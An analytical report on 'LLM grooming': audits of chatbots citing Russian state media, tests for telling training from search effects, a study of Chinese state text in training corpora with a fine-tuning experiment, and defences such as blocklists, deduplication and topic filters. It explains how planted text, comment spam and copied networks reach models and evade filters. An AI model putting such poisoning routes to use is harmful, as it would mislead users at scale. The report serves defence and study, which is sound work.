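| GDI, October 2026 | Claims without mainstream coverage, two models | 128 per model | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| The same audit | The same claims | 128 per model | Presented the claim as true | About 20% and 34% |
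| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues for NATO StratCom COE, November 2026 | 54 questions on Latvia's election, four assistants | 18,263 in three languages | Cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced | 34.6% Russian, 9.8% English, 4.0% Latvian |

The audits in the table used different questions and scoring rules, so they can't establish whether chatbots improved between March and October 2025 or became far worse in 2026. GDI chose claims that chatbots were likely to get wrong and counted cautious answers as repetition, while NATO asked ordinary questions about an election and did not count falsehoods at all. Measuring a trend would require the same questions, languages and scoring rules at each date. The auditor would also have to add new claims, because old ones attract debunkings, and record the results for old and new claims separately.

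Comparisons between companies are just as unstable from one audit to the next. ChatGPT cited the most Russian state sources in ISD's audit and Gemini the fewest. Gemini also did best in Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), in which the Latvian investigative newsroom put four questions to each of five chatbots. But on NATO's Russian-language questions, Gemini had the highest figure at 57.5%, followed by Claude at 41.4%, Google AI Overviews at 20% and OpenAI Search at 16.8%. The companies released new models between these audits, and the products tested also differed, so none of the rankings is a safe guide to which chatbot to use now.

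Companies can also change a product in the middle of an audit. Shortly before the Latvian election, Claude almost stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti. An auditor who tested it only in the final week would have missed how it behaved in August. Published data should therefore include the date of each answer, along with the model's version, the full question and the scoring decision.

### Whether data voids explain the results

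NATO's researchers found that hostile-state sources appeared most often in chatbots' answers on well-documented topics. The rates, presumably among the Russian-language answers, were 54.3% for history, language and minorities, and 52.9% for the positions of political parties. A question about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers had a rate of 80%. If data voids explained why chatbots cite Russian sources, those sources should appear mostly where reliable ones are scarce.

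Defence24 compares that 80% with 56.7% for a neutrally worded question about minority-language rights and attributes the gap to the wording. But discrimination and language rights are different subjects, so the gap may also reflect what people have published about each. Neither subject is obscure, yet even the neutral question had a high rate.

The two studies counted different things, so their findings can both be right. Alyukov and colleagues looked for links to Pravda, while NATO's researchers looked for citations of any hostile-state source. NATO's researchers found 4,531 such citations. Most were to openly Russian institutions, such as the Foreign Ministry and Sputnik, or to established Russian-language sites, and only 44, or 1%, were to Pravda. A chatbot may cite Pravda only when it finds nothing better, yet still cite the Foreign Ministry on questions with plenty of good sources. Checking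 which questions produced the 44 Pravda citations would test this directly.

A topic can also be well documented in one language and poorly documented in another. Latvian historians and journalists have written plenty about the Soviet period, but a chatbot that searches in Russian may find mostly material from Moscow. The Swedish audit only partly fits this idea. Reliable coverage of Swedish politics is presumably even scarcer in Somali than in Russian, yet fewer than 1% of the Somali answers cited hostile-state sources. A shortage of good pages isn't enough unless somebody has also published bad ones, and Russia has spent decades producing material for Russian speakers abroad.

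The gap between assistants also weakens the data-void explanation. Gemini cited hostile-state sources in 57.5% of its Russian-language answers and OpenAI Search in 16.8%, on the same questions over the same period. If no acceptable sources had existed, OpenAI Search could hardly have avoided hostile ones so often. Much of the difference must come from the search indexes the companies use and how their systems choose among results.

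GDI's audit can't settle the matter either, because it included no well-covered topics for comparison. Its researchers chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage and attributed the high rates to that lack of coverage. To find out how much data voids contribute, they would have needed to ask the same two models about equally false claims that the mainstream press had covered.

Data voids and grooming are compatible explanations, because a void helps explain why planted text reaches an answer, and grooming concerns why someone planted it. Lawfare, an American publication on national security, discusses deliberate grooming as part of the data-void problem. Pravda's lack of focus is weak evidence against the grooming theory. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network exploiting voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material on everything, but a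 network that copies everything will fill many voids without knowing in advance where they are.

NATO's results also contradicted an earlier statement by the centre's director, Jānis Sārts. According to Jauns.lv's *Сартс*, he said in September that someone had most likely taken deliberate steps to poison language models ahead of the Latvian election, partly because a test in another country had shown no comparable Russian influence. The full study found a substantial rate in Sweden and no increase before the Latvian vote. The researchers concluded that the differences came mainly from how the assistants retrieve sources.

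The lack of an increase is good evidence against a successful last-minute campaign but weaker evidence against a slower one, since pages published years ago would raise the rate throughout the ten weeks. Claude also suddenly moved away from two Russian outlets, which could have hidden a rise in other assistants' citations.

### Estimating how many people see such answers

The American Sunlight Project has tried to turn audit results into a number of exposures. It estimates that chatbots give users in the EU at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine every month. The calculation multiplies five quantities for each country and adds up the results:

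exposures = news users × visits per user × share of visits about Ukraine × prompts per visit × share of answers with Russian influence

The Project estimated the number of news users by multiplying each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, according to the Reuters Institute's 2025 *Digital News Report*. It assumed one visit per person per month, which is surely too low, as the Project acknowledges. If people visited weekly, the total would be more than four times as high. But using whole populations may overstate the number of users, because it includes children, who probably use chatbots for news less than the adults the institute surveys.

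The Project used Google Trends to estimate the share of visits about Ukraine. Google Trends scores a search topic relative to the most popular topic in a comparison. In the Project's example, people search only for Donald Trump and the football World Cup, so if Trump scores 50 and the World Cup 100, Trump has a third of all searches. Real searches cover many other subjects, and leaving some of them out of the comparison makes Ukraine's share too large. The Project notes that it also missed searches about the war that mention neither Ukraine nor Russia, which makes the share too small. The method also assumes that people ask chatbots about the same subjects they look up on Google.

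The Project took the average number of prompts per visit from the Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use software. The average covers visits on all subjects, and the Project expects conversations about news to be longer.

Germany's figures allow a rough check of these steps. The Project's discussion implies that about 4% of Germans get news from chatbots, or some 3.3 million visits a month. Its 126,710 German exposures imply about 704,000 answers on Ukraine, or roughly one for every five visits. That ratio is believable if most visits include several prompts and only a small share of those prompts concern Ukraine.

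The last factor is the most problematic. The Project used ISD's 18%, but two-thirds of ISD's questions were biased or malicious. If ordinary users ask mostly neutral questions, ISD's 11% is a better choice and lowers the estimate to about 308,000. Using the 11% rate and assuming weekly visits raises it to 1.3 million. The Project calls its figure a conservative baseline, but it can't serve as a minimum because it has errors in both directions.

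The 18% also differs from what the Project set out to measure, which was how often people see "groomed outputs". An answer that quotes the Russian Foreign Ministry on peace talks counts towards the 18%, even if the chatbot names the ministry and nobody wrote the page for machines. ISD found two Pravda links in 300 answers. At that rate, the Project's estimate of 2.8 million answers about Ukraine would include at most about 19,000 with a Pravda link. That figure is based on only two links and excludes claims that reached the chatbots through other sites, but it is less than 4% of the published total.

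Each figure counts answers, and one person may receive several. It also doesn't show how many people read the cited source or believed it. A high estimate can help Kremlin campaigns justify their budgets. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots. Direct counts from that data could replace the survey, Google Trends and the borrowed average.

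## Telling the effect of training from the effect of search

An audit of a chatbot with search on can't determine whether anyone poisoned its training data. A model trained on clean text can repeat a planted story that appears in its search results, and a model that learned the story in training can answer correctly because its search results include a debunking.

Search can also produce large differences between languages. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), a study of seven AI systems, reports that questions in Russian led to 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English. Of the citations to a country's own outlets, 16.7% went to state-controlled ones when the question was in the national language, and 6.0% when it was in English. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which multilingual search favoured pages in the language of the question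 or in widely used languages. Search could also have produced the language gap in NATO's audit of Latvia's election, without any difference in what the models had learned.

### Search off, and claims from before and after the cutoff

The easiest test is to ask the same model the same questions with search off, preferably through the developer API, where an auditor can fix the model version. If the false claim disappears, the chatbot probably got it from search. The test could still miss some trace of the claim in the weights, because developers often train chatbots to decline questions about events they can't look up.

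If the claim remains, the chatbot didn't need search to produce it, but it may simply be agreeing with the question. An auditor can measure this with control claims, which are equally plausible falsehoods that nobody has ever published:

training signal = acceptance rate for planted claims − acceptance rate for control claims

If a model accepts 12% of the planted claims and 10% of the controls, nearly all of its errors are probably guesses. A large difference suggests that it learned the planted claims in training, but doesn't show which documents it learned them from. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* traces quotations through the Russian press. It estimates that when other Russian outlets used a quotation after state-controlled media had, 24.2% of the time they did so because state-controlled media had used it. For the radio station Echo of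 Moscow, the figure was 24.7%. A model could therefore learn a state claim from an outlet that the state doesn't control.

Testing a model with a claim that first appeared after its training data ended rules out training more firmly as the source of its answer. The claim should be several months newer than the stated cutoff, since developers may add recent text in later stages of training. It should also contain a new name or detail, because propagandists reuse old stories.

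A claim published before a model's training cutoff might have been in the training data, but its date doesn't show that it was. Better evidence comes from testing two versions of the model without search, one with a cutoff before the claim was published and one with a cutoff after. If only the newer version repeats the claim, training becomes a more likely explanation, although the versions will differ in other ways too.

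### Completion tests and base models

Completion tests like those DFRLab ran on Llama can show that a model was very probably trained on a text, but not which copy it learned from or whether it treats the text's claims as true. A failed test is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the text.

A base model can also help show when a belief arose. An investigator can give it an unfinished sentence and compare the probabilities of a true and a false ending. If the false ending is already more probable, the later assistant training didn't create the preference. Ceron and colleagues studied political opinions in a similar way. Across eight policy issues, the stances in open training corpora correlated strongly with those of the models trained on them (r = 0.88), and the correlation was already present in most of the base models. But the stances in the corpora were very similar to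 one another, so the study can't show how a model trained on a different mix would have answered.

### Training with and without the suspect text

Researchers can directly test whether suspect documents change a model's answers only by changing the training data. Ideally, they would train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with the suspect documents and all their copies removed. This is too expensive at commercial scale, so they usually take an existing open model and train one copy further on the suspect text. They train another copy on the same amount of comparable text, because any further training can change a model's answers. The difference between the two copies shows how the suspect text can affect that model, but the effect on a commercial model may differ because its developer mixed the suspect text with far more text.

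### Chinese state text in a training corpus

Waight and colleagues combined several of these methods in six studies, published in *Nature* in 2026. They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 newspaper articles they had traced to central government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

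They compared these with 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX and counted a match when the similarity, based on shared five-word runs, was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% shared copied text, and the other judged that 95% did. The 3.1 million matching documents are the 1.64% reported earlier. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to that average rate, far less often than those about political leaders. The same method matched only 0.13% of the documents to Chinese Wikipedia.

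Most of the matches shared only some passages with a state article, often because official phrases had spread across the Chinese internet. The count is therefore a better measure of how widely state-written language appears than of how many propaganda articles are in the corpus.

### Memorised phrases

For commercial models, Waight and colleagues looked for memorised text instead. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of the state material and 1,000 most distinctive of other Chinese web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and counted it as memorised if the model's ending was close enough to the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. A stricter definition of a match roughly halved the rates.

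Official Chinese is formulaic, so the models might have guessed the endings. But the researchers found that in a sample of CulturaX, only 6% of the state openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess.

This is good evidence that the models had been trained on state-written language. The researchers deliberately chose common, distinctive phrases, so the percentages don't measure the share of state documents that the models had memorised.

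### The added-training experiment

To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, in its 13-billion-parameter version, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
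- Chinese web documents of similar length from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated material

Each copy then received the same instruction tuning, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a model that had received only the instruction tuning. The copy trained on 6,400 passages of scripted news gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the added text had made no difference. The passages were at most 512 tokens long, so they totalled no more than about 3.3 million tokens.

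The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, though less so, which means part of the 80% comes from training on Chinese text in general. The comparison with unscripted news is the best guide to what the scripts added, but it's imperfect because the topic categories were broad and the scripted articles may have covered more flattering subjects.

The content of the answers changed too. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, as did the copy trained on 64,000 passages of web text. The copy trained on the same amount of scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The copy trained on unscripted news also answered that China is not an autocracy, but described a hybrid system.

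The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread most to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. It also reached English. The effect was weaker when the instruction tuning was in Chinese. A repeat with Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

Waight and colleagues say their experiment demonstrates a plausible mechanism. They trained the models on the state text last, which probably increased its influence, and they don't know how closely this resembles commercial training.

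### Commercial models in different languages

If state media influence commercial models in the same way, answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to an English prompt. Both answers were translated into one language so that the assistants couldn't tell which had been in Chinese. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions, the figure was 52.8%, no different from chance.

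With a language model as the judge, the rate was 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. It was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The pattern also held for questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The model versions tested had no built-in web search when developers called them directly, so search can't explain the gap.

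Factors other than planted text could also make a model's answers more favourable to China. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies, and that outsiders can't easily separate these influences. Chinese text that the state did not write may also be more favourable to China than English text is. A developer's own choices can matter more than the language of the question. In the same *Nature* paper, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts, in both languages.

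The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The researchers asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English. The less free a country's press was, the more often the answer in the national language was the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages differed little, or the English answer was more favourable.

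The pattern held with other measures of media freedom, and mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. It generally didn't appear for questions in the same languages about the United States or China, so these languages don't simply produce more flattering answers about every government. The result is a correlation, though, and countries with a free press differ from the others in many ways, including how much text they put online. Russia isn't among the 37 countries, presumably because so many Russian speakers live elsewhere.

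Most of the main tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues report on their website that they repeated the memorisation, language and cross-country studies with newer models. They acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that media control best explains the results of all six. That seems reasonable for China, where they have evidence at every step from corpus to answer, but for the other countries they have only the final comparison.

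### What the studies imply for covert campaigns

The Chinese material was written for human readers, though some of it was covert in that commercial newspapers ran government scripts as ordinary news. Waight and colleagues compare the mechanism to data poisoning, but say it "does not necessarily require intent" and believe that the influence so far has been unintentional. Their small study of public health information on vaccine schedules suggested that other institutions can influence models in the same way.

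The researchers expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a lot, use consistent wording and write in a language that few other countries use and that is scarce in training data. A state that censors its critics also removes competing text. Pravda publishes a lot, and its copies keep much of their sources' wording, but it can't silence the German or French press. The 3.1 million matches in one filtered corpus are also nearly 80 times the roughly 40,000 English Pravda pages that DFRLab found in the unfiltered archive.

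The studies also measured how favourable answers were to a government, not whether a model repeats a particular invented story. They make it more plausible that a large covert campaign could shift the general slant of a model's answers, especially in a small language, but they don't show that any campaign has done so, or that a few thousand pages could make a model report a purchase that never happened.

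### A claim that appears in Russian but not in English

Suppose a chatbot with search says in Russian that President Zelenskyy bought the Vuni Palace hotel in Cyprus, one of Storm-1516's inventions, but rejects the story in English. An investigator could run these tests in order:

1. Ask the question about 20 times in each language, on the same day and from the same country, with a bilingual speaker checking that the wording is equivalent. If the gap disappears, chance, location or translation probably caused it. If it remains, continue.
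2. Save the pages that the chatbot cites. If only the Russian answers cite pages that repeat the story, search is the leading explanation. If no cited page contains it, the chatbot may have used a page it didn't cite, or learned the story in training.
3. Turn search off. If the Russian answers no longer contain the story, search was probably necessary. If the story remains only in Russian, the cause may be in the model. If it now appears in both languages, English search results had probably been correcting the model.
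4. With search still off, paste the saved Russian pages into the English conversation and the English pages into the Russian one. If the false answer moves with the pages, the languages differ mainly in what search finds. If it stays in Russian, the model itself handles the claim differently in the two languages.
5. If the story survived without search, check the cutoff and ask about control claims, such as an invented purchase of another hotel. If the story is newer than the training data, or the model accepts the controls equally often, it is probably guessing. If the model accepts only the planted story, it probably learned it in training. An even stronger sign would be the model naming the Vuni Palace when asked an open question about Zelenskyy's property.
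6. If the developer has released the base model, give it the opening of a planted Russian article. A long, near-exact completion shows that the text was very probably in the training data. A failure leaves the matter open.
7. Train one copy of an open model on the planted articles and another on matched Russian news without the story. If only the first copy repeats it, and more often in Russian than in English, the articles are capable of causing such a gap. If neither does, that amount of text was too little for that model.

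With a closed commercial model, the investigator can't run the sixth test and has to use a different model for the seventh. The investigator can then conclude at most that the model probably learned the story in training. To trace the story to Storm-1516's own pages, the investigator would also need evidence that those pages were in the corpus and that the model hadn't learned the story from someone else's report of it.

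## Choosing defences for training data and for search

A corpus builder who finds a planted article can delete it before training. A chatbot with search can still find the same page later, so its developer also has to screen the search results for each question. In both places, a filter gives no warning when it misses planted text, so whoever chooses a defence should also decide how to detect when it fails.

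### Blocking known domains

Blocking a campaign's addresses takes almost no computing and removes every page on the listed sites, however well written. *TildeOpen LLM*, which presents a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, reviewed the 300 most frequent domains in each language's raw data. It then removed unwanted sites using public blacklists and its own lists, which covered propaganda sites that EU authorities had banned.

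Reviewing the most frequent domains finds large outlets but misses small or new ones. EEAS (2026), a threat report by the EU's diplomatic service, describes a "near-continuous creation" of fake news outlets. The report counted 10,500 websites and social media channels in the incidents it documented in 2025, and doesn't claim to have found them all.

A domain list also misses reposts, which made up most of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. A builder can look for such gaps by searching the finished corpus for unusual names from planted stories, such as the Vuni Palace hotel, and checking the addresses of the matches. Matches on unlisted sites may be reposts, new campaign domains or debunkings, so someone has to read them. The builder also needs to sample the pages that the list removed, to catch mistakes such as blocking the Slovak daily *Pravda*.

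### Removing copies

Deduplication works on sites that nobody has listed, because it compares the text itself. TildeOpen's developers used the program Onion, which marks a paragraph as a duplicate when more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared before. They dropped any document in which duplicate paragraphs made up more than half of the text.

For most languages, they ran Onion on all the data at once. For French and German, which had too much data for that, they ran it on each source dataset separately, and for English they relied on the deduplication that the datasets' compilers had already done. A French Pravda article that appeared in two source datasets could therefore remain in the data twice. Onion also can't match a translation with its original, so an article in 30 languages can leave 30 copies.

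Deduplication also removes copies of true reports. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 copies of one false article and 100 independent reports that contradict it. Deduplication cuts the false share from 91% to 1%. But if the 100 true reports are all reprints of one news agency story, one copy of each version remains and the false share is 50%. Deduplication therefore helps most when several journalists have reported the story separately. Clusters of near-identical articles in the finished corpus suggest that the deduplication program requires too close a match or that the builder ran it separately on different parts of the data.

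### TildeOpen's topic filter

After applying the domain lists, TildeOpen's developers still found Russian text with strong anti-Western sentiment and anti-Ukrainian propaganda. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that often occur together, and deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The model's Russian data comes to 77.5 billion tokens. If the deleted documents were of average length, they held about 4 billion more, equal to roughly 40% of the developers' Latvian text.

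The developers' reason was that Russian state-controlled media pollute the public web with falsehoods, which then reach the systems built on language models. A topic filter can remove propaganda that no domain list would catch, including reposts and rewritten articles, as long as the text uses the usual vocabulary of its subject. The developers also don't need to know about a particular campaign to filter out its text.

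The serious objection is that the filter can't separate propaganda from other writing on the same subject. A TASS report on the war and an exiled Russian journalist's investigation of Bucha share much of their vocabulary and could easily end up in the same cluster. The filter probably also removed work by historians of Soviet repression, Ukrainians who write in Russian and gay Russians describing their lives. Russia prosecutes people for some of this writing, so a filter meant to exclude Kremlin propaganda may also exclude work by the Kremlin's critics.

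Even as a defence against propaganda, the filter could backfire. It deletes true and false text together, so if unusual wording puts a few propaganda pages in another cluster, little Russian text remains to contradict them. It also applies only to Russian, so translations of the same stories stay in the corpus unless the domain lists or other filters remove them.

The developers' benchmark comparisons of their base model with others can't show whether the filter worked, because the benchmarks test grammar, reading comprehension and exam-style knowledge, and the other models differ from TildeOpen in many ways besides the filter. A direct test would be to train two smaller models, one with the deleted 5% and one without it, and ask both in Russian about planted claims and well-established history. The filtered model might reject the planted claims more often but get many more history questions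 wrong, and the test would measure both effects.

Builders could also narrow the filter by exempting a list of independent Russian-language publishers, or by reading a sample from each cluster before deleting it. Both require people who know the language and the subject, which is presumably why deleting whole clusters appeals to small teams.

### Comments, snapshots and provenance

Graf and colleagues, who developed the HALFLIFE estimate, propose several defences against planted comments but have not tested them. The table lists them with the probable drawbacks and signs of failure, inferred from how each defence would work.

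| Proposed measure | What it should stop | Probable cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove comments during text extraction, or filter them separately | Planted comments under other people's articles | Loss of useful discussion | Known comments still appear in the extracted text |
| Flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight | Automated posting on open sites | Less influence for small blogs and forums | Planted text turns up on pages that require an account |
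| Compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag new comments | Comments added after the first crawl | Storage, and many false alarms from ordinary comments | Planted text was already in the first copy |
| Have websites require accounts, limit posting rates and moderate comments | Planted comments before any crawler sees them | Fewer genuine comments, and work for site owners | The same comment appears on many sites in the next crawl |

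Separating comments from articles looks like the most promising defence, since most planted comments got through text extraction and the later filters scored only whole pages. A separate filter could then keep a detailed answer on a programming forum and drop a 37-word recommendation of a car maker, so the builder wouldn't have to discard all comments. But the software has to recognise each site's comment system. WordPress accounts for 85.2% of the pages with comments in the study, so supporting it alone would cover most of them. WordPress's default settings allowed anonymous comments in the team's test installation, and changing those defaults could also protect many sites whose owners never change the settings.

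Comparing snapshots requires an earlier copy of the page. In Common Crawl's November 2025 release, about 72% of pages were at addresses that an earlier crawl had visited, so the comparison is possible for most pages. If a builder compared whole pages instead of only comments, a sudden change in an old article might also reveal a hacked site, a new owner or a vandalised encyclopedia entry. The builder would still need a way to separate these from routine updates.

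None of the comment defences affects Pravda, whose operators control the whole page. Recording provenance helps against every type of campaign, although it doesn't stop planted text by itself. For each document, the builder keeps the address, the crawl date and a note of any copies that deduplication removed. If a researcher exposes a campaign a year later, the builder can find its pages and remove them before the next training run. The record should also link rewritten text to the original page. Documents without an address are an obvious sign that the record is incomplete.

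Publishing such records helps campaigns as well as outside investigators. Graf and colleagues point out that developers of open corpora reveal their sources and filters, which an adversary could study. A builder could publish the addresses in a finished corpus while keeping the newest additions to its blocklist private for a few months, though outsiders couldn't check those additions for mistakes in the meantime.

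### Checking a model before release

Later training removes some planted behaviours but not others, so the developer has to test the finished model for whatever the corpus filters missed.

The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes one possible test, a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language. The institute asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages, covering 14 propaganda narratives in neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 for repeating Russian talking points. Experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that monitors propaganda, validated the scoring. Anthropic's Claude models came first, while Mistral's models were in the bottom third.

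The ranking may be biased because a Claude model was the judge, and language models may favour answers written in their own style. The experts' validation reduces this concern, but a second judge from another company would reduce it further. For a developer, comparing two versions of its own model is more useful than the ranking. If a new version scores much worse than the last on the same questions with search off, something in its training has changed how it handles these narratives.

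A benchmark of well-known narratives can miss obscure fabricated claims, such as a hotel purchase that never happened. To test for these, a developer could keep a growing list of planted claims from published investigations and ask the model about each one in the languages the campaign used. The test should also include unpublished control claims and indirect tasks, such as Slocum and colleagues' smart oven task.

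If the model fails a test for a planted claim, the developer can search the corpus for the claim, train the model further on accurate documents or delay the release. Testing costs little compared with pretraining, but it covers only known claims. The developer will learn of others when users or outside auditors find them.

### Exclusion lists in search

A search exclusion list keeps chosen sites out of the pages a chatbot reads. A company can change the list in minutes, without retraining the model. A legal ban on an outlet doesn't by itself keep chatbots from using it, since the chatbots in Maristany de las Casas's audit still cited Russian state media.

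GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim barely changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. With so few answers, the list could have reduced agreement by ten percentage points without the test showing it. Still, a company shouldn't judge a list by whether the blocked sites disappear, because the claim can reach the chatbot through a repost or an unlisted site.

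NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) reports a much better result from combining a list with debunkings. NewsGuard limited a commercial model to sources it had rated reliable. If a question or answer matched a false claim in NewsGuard's database, the system also gave the model the debunking. On 30 prompts about Russian claims, the protected model never repeated one, while ten leading chatbots repeated them 20% of the time.

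NewsGuard sells both datasets, and it compared its own system with other companies' chatbots instead of comparing the same model with and without the data. The test also used only thirty prompts, and a system that fails up to about 10% of the time could plausibly pass all of them. NewsGuard presumably already had a debunking for each claim it tested, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle a new claim. GDI's result suggests that the debunkings helped more than the source list. That is only a guess, because the two tests used different systems and claims, but it would be easy to check by testing each dataset separately.

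Which sites are blocked also matters. In Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues' audit of Latvia's election, Pravda accounted for only 1% of hostile-state citations, so a blocklist limited to covert networks would have left almost all of them in place. Adding official Russian institutions would remove far more, but it would also remove the Foreign Ministry's statement, which a user needs when asking what Moscow has said about a treaty.

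### Labelling state-affiliated sources

For such cases, labelling a source is better than excluding it. The chatbot can quote the ministry or Sputnik and say that the Russian government controls the source. The assistants in the Latvian audit rarely did this. The label should be in the same sentence as the claim, because many users will not open the link.

Labels require someone to classify the sources, and they should describe editorial control. Government funding is too crude a test because it would put the BBC in the same category as RT. Labels work only for sources with a known owner. A newly invented newspaper would have no label, and users might take the missing label as a sign of independence. A company can measure how well its labelling works by counting how many of the answers that rely on sources it has classified state the affiliation. It should check separately whether the labels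 change the model's own judgement, since Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models barely distinguished between reliable and unreliable news sites.

### Counting independent sources

A chatbot could also be required to find a second source before it states a claim as fact. This would stop a lone false article, such as Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking, but a network that copies its own articles can supply as many pages as needed. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Steven Brill, said that Pravda had published an average of about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims. That figure seems to come from dividing 3.6 million articles a year by 207 claims, which gives about 17,400. If so, it is much too high, because it counts Pravda's reposts of ordinary news as articles about the false claims. But even ten copies would satisfy a rule requiring three sources.

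The chatbot therefore has to count original sources instead of pages. It can group results that share text, quotations or a cited authority, and treat each group as one source. Claude did something similar when GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of the village of Volnoye. It reported the claim, but noted that every report it had found came from Sputnik or TASS, both citing the Russian Defence Ministry, and that it had found no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or independent monitoring groups.

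A strict rule would also reject true exclusives, such as a local newspaper's investigation of its own council. A single origin is therefore a better reason to attribute a claim to its source than to call it false. The rule can also let a planted story through when a campaign uses a language model to write differently worded versions of it. An auditor can look for this by saving the pages behind an answer and checking whether supposedly independent articles share quotations or unusual details.

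### Declining to answer and filling data voids

When a chatbot finds no reliable source for a claim, it can tell the user that it could not confirm it. This is safer than repeating the only page available, but failing to find evidence doesn't mean the event didn't happen. During a war, the first true report from a village may also come from one person, and confidently denying it would be as unjustified as repeating propaganda.

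Declining to answer makes the chatbot less useful on obscure subjects and breaking news. To measure this loss, an auditor can mix planted claims with true but little-known events that at least one reliable outlet has covered. If the chatbot declines both equally often, it is avoiding the subject without distinguishing planted claims from true ones.

Publishing reliable material helps every search engine and chatbot that finds it, and requires no agreement with their developers. It is the natural remedy if Alyukov and colleagues are right that chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites because credible information is missing. News coverage may have corrected chatbots' answers about bixonimania in this way. A public body that is the subject of an invented story can post a short denial with the correct facts in each language the story is circulating in. The page should load without JavaScript so that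 simple crawlers can save its text.

Nobody has time to debunk everything that Pravda copies. Debunking an obscure claim also makes it better known, so it makes sense to start with claims that chatbots already repeat. The publisher can ask chatbots the same questions before and after publishing a debunking and record whether they cite it.

More material will not help much if the chatbot already has access to good sources but uses bad ones, as may have happened on the well-documented topics in the Latvian audit. In such cases, the company has to change how its search system ranks or selects pages.

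### What public bodies and companies did in 2026

In March 2026, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, wrote in the foreword to the EEAS report that operators were "grooming" language models by flooding the internet with false information. The report's deterrence plan targets the people and companies that enable such campaigns, including intermediaries and service providers. Its tools are sanctions, law enforcement, digital regulation and work to make societies more resilient.

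Acting against operators can remove planted text at the source, but results so far are mixed. The cloned encyclopedias about Armenia stayed online until after the election, and Pravda kept publishing after the EU sanctioned its reported founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko.

The clearest request to AI companies came in April, when the EU official Chiara Zannini called on developers to cooperate in identifying attempts to groom their models (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies*). Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, had argued for similar cooperation between governments, companies and civil society, since much of the expertise is in private firms. She concedes that it is "difficult to prove" that manipulating training data is Pravda's official strategy, but she treats citations by chatbots and Wikipedia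 as a sign that Pravda has succeeded in manipulating the data, which citations can't establish.

Cooperation between outside researchers and developers could be practical. Researchers know which sites and claims belong to a campaign, but only developers can see what their crawlers collected, what passed their filters and which pages their search tools retrieved. If researchers supplied addresses, sample texts and dates, developers could report the number of matches at each stage without publishing their corpora. A shared blocklist would carry more risk, because one wrong entry could remove a legitimate publisher from several chatbots at once. It would need published criteria and a quick way to appeal.

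The EU also gained stronger powers over AI developers in August. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the European Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office, which can investigate and fine companies. The risks it will monitor include "harmful manipulation", though that phrase describes models manipulating people better than it describes outsiders planting text in training data. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission first used these powers to ask leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. A request for figures on planted text in training data would be a modest addition, and would give outsiders their first numbers from inside a commercial corpus.

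TildeOpen's developers have given an unusually detailed public account of removing propaganda before training. Much less is known about changes to search. Claude suddenly moved away from two Russian outlets before the Latvian election, which shows how quickly a chatbot's sources can change. Without an explanation from Anthropic, outsiders can't tell whether the company blocked the outlets, changed its ranking or switched to a different search index, so other developers can't learn much from the change.
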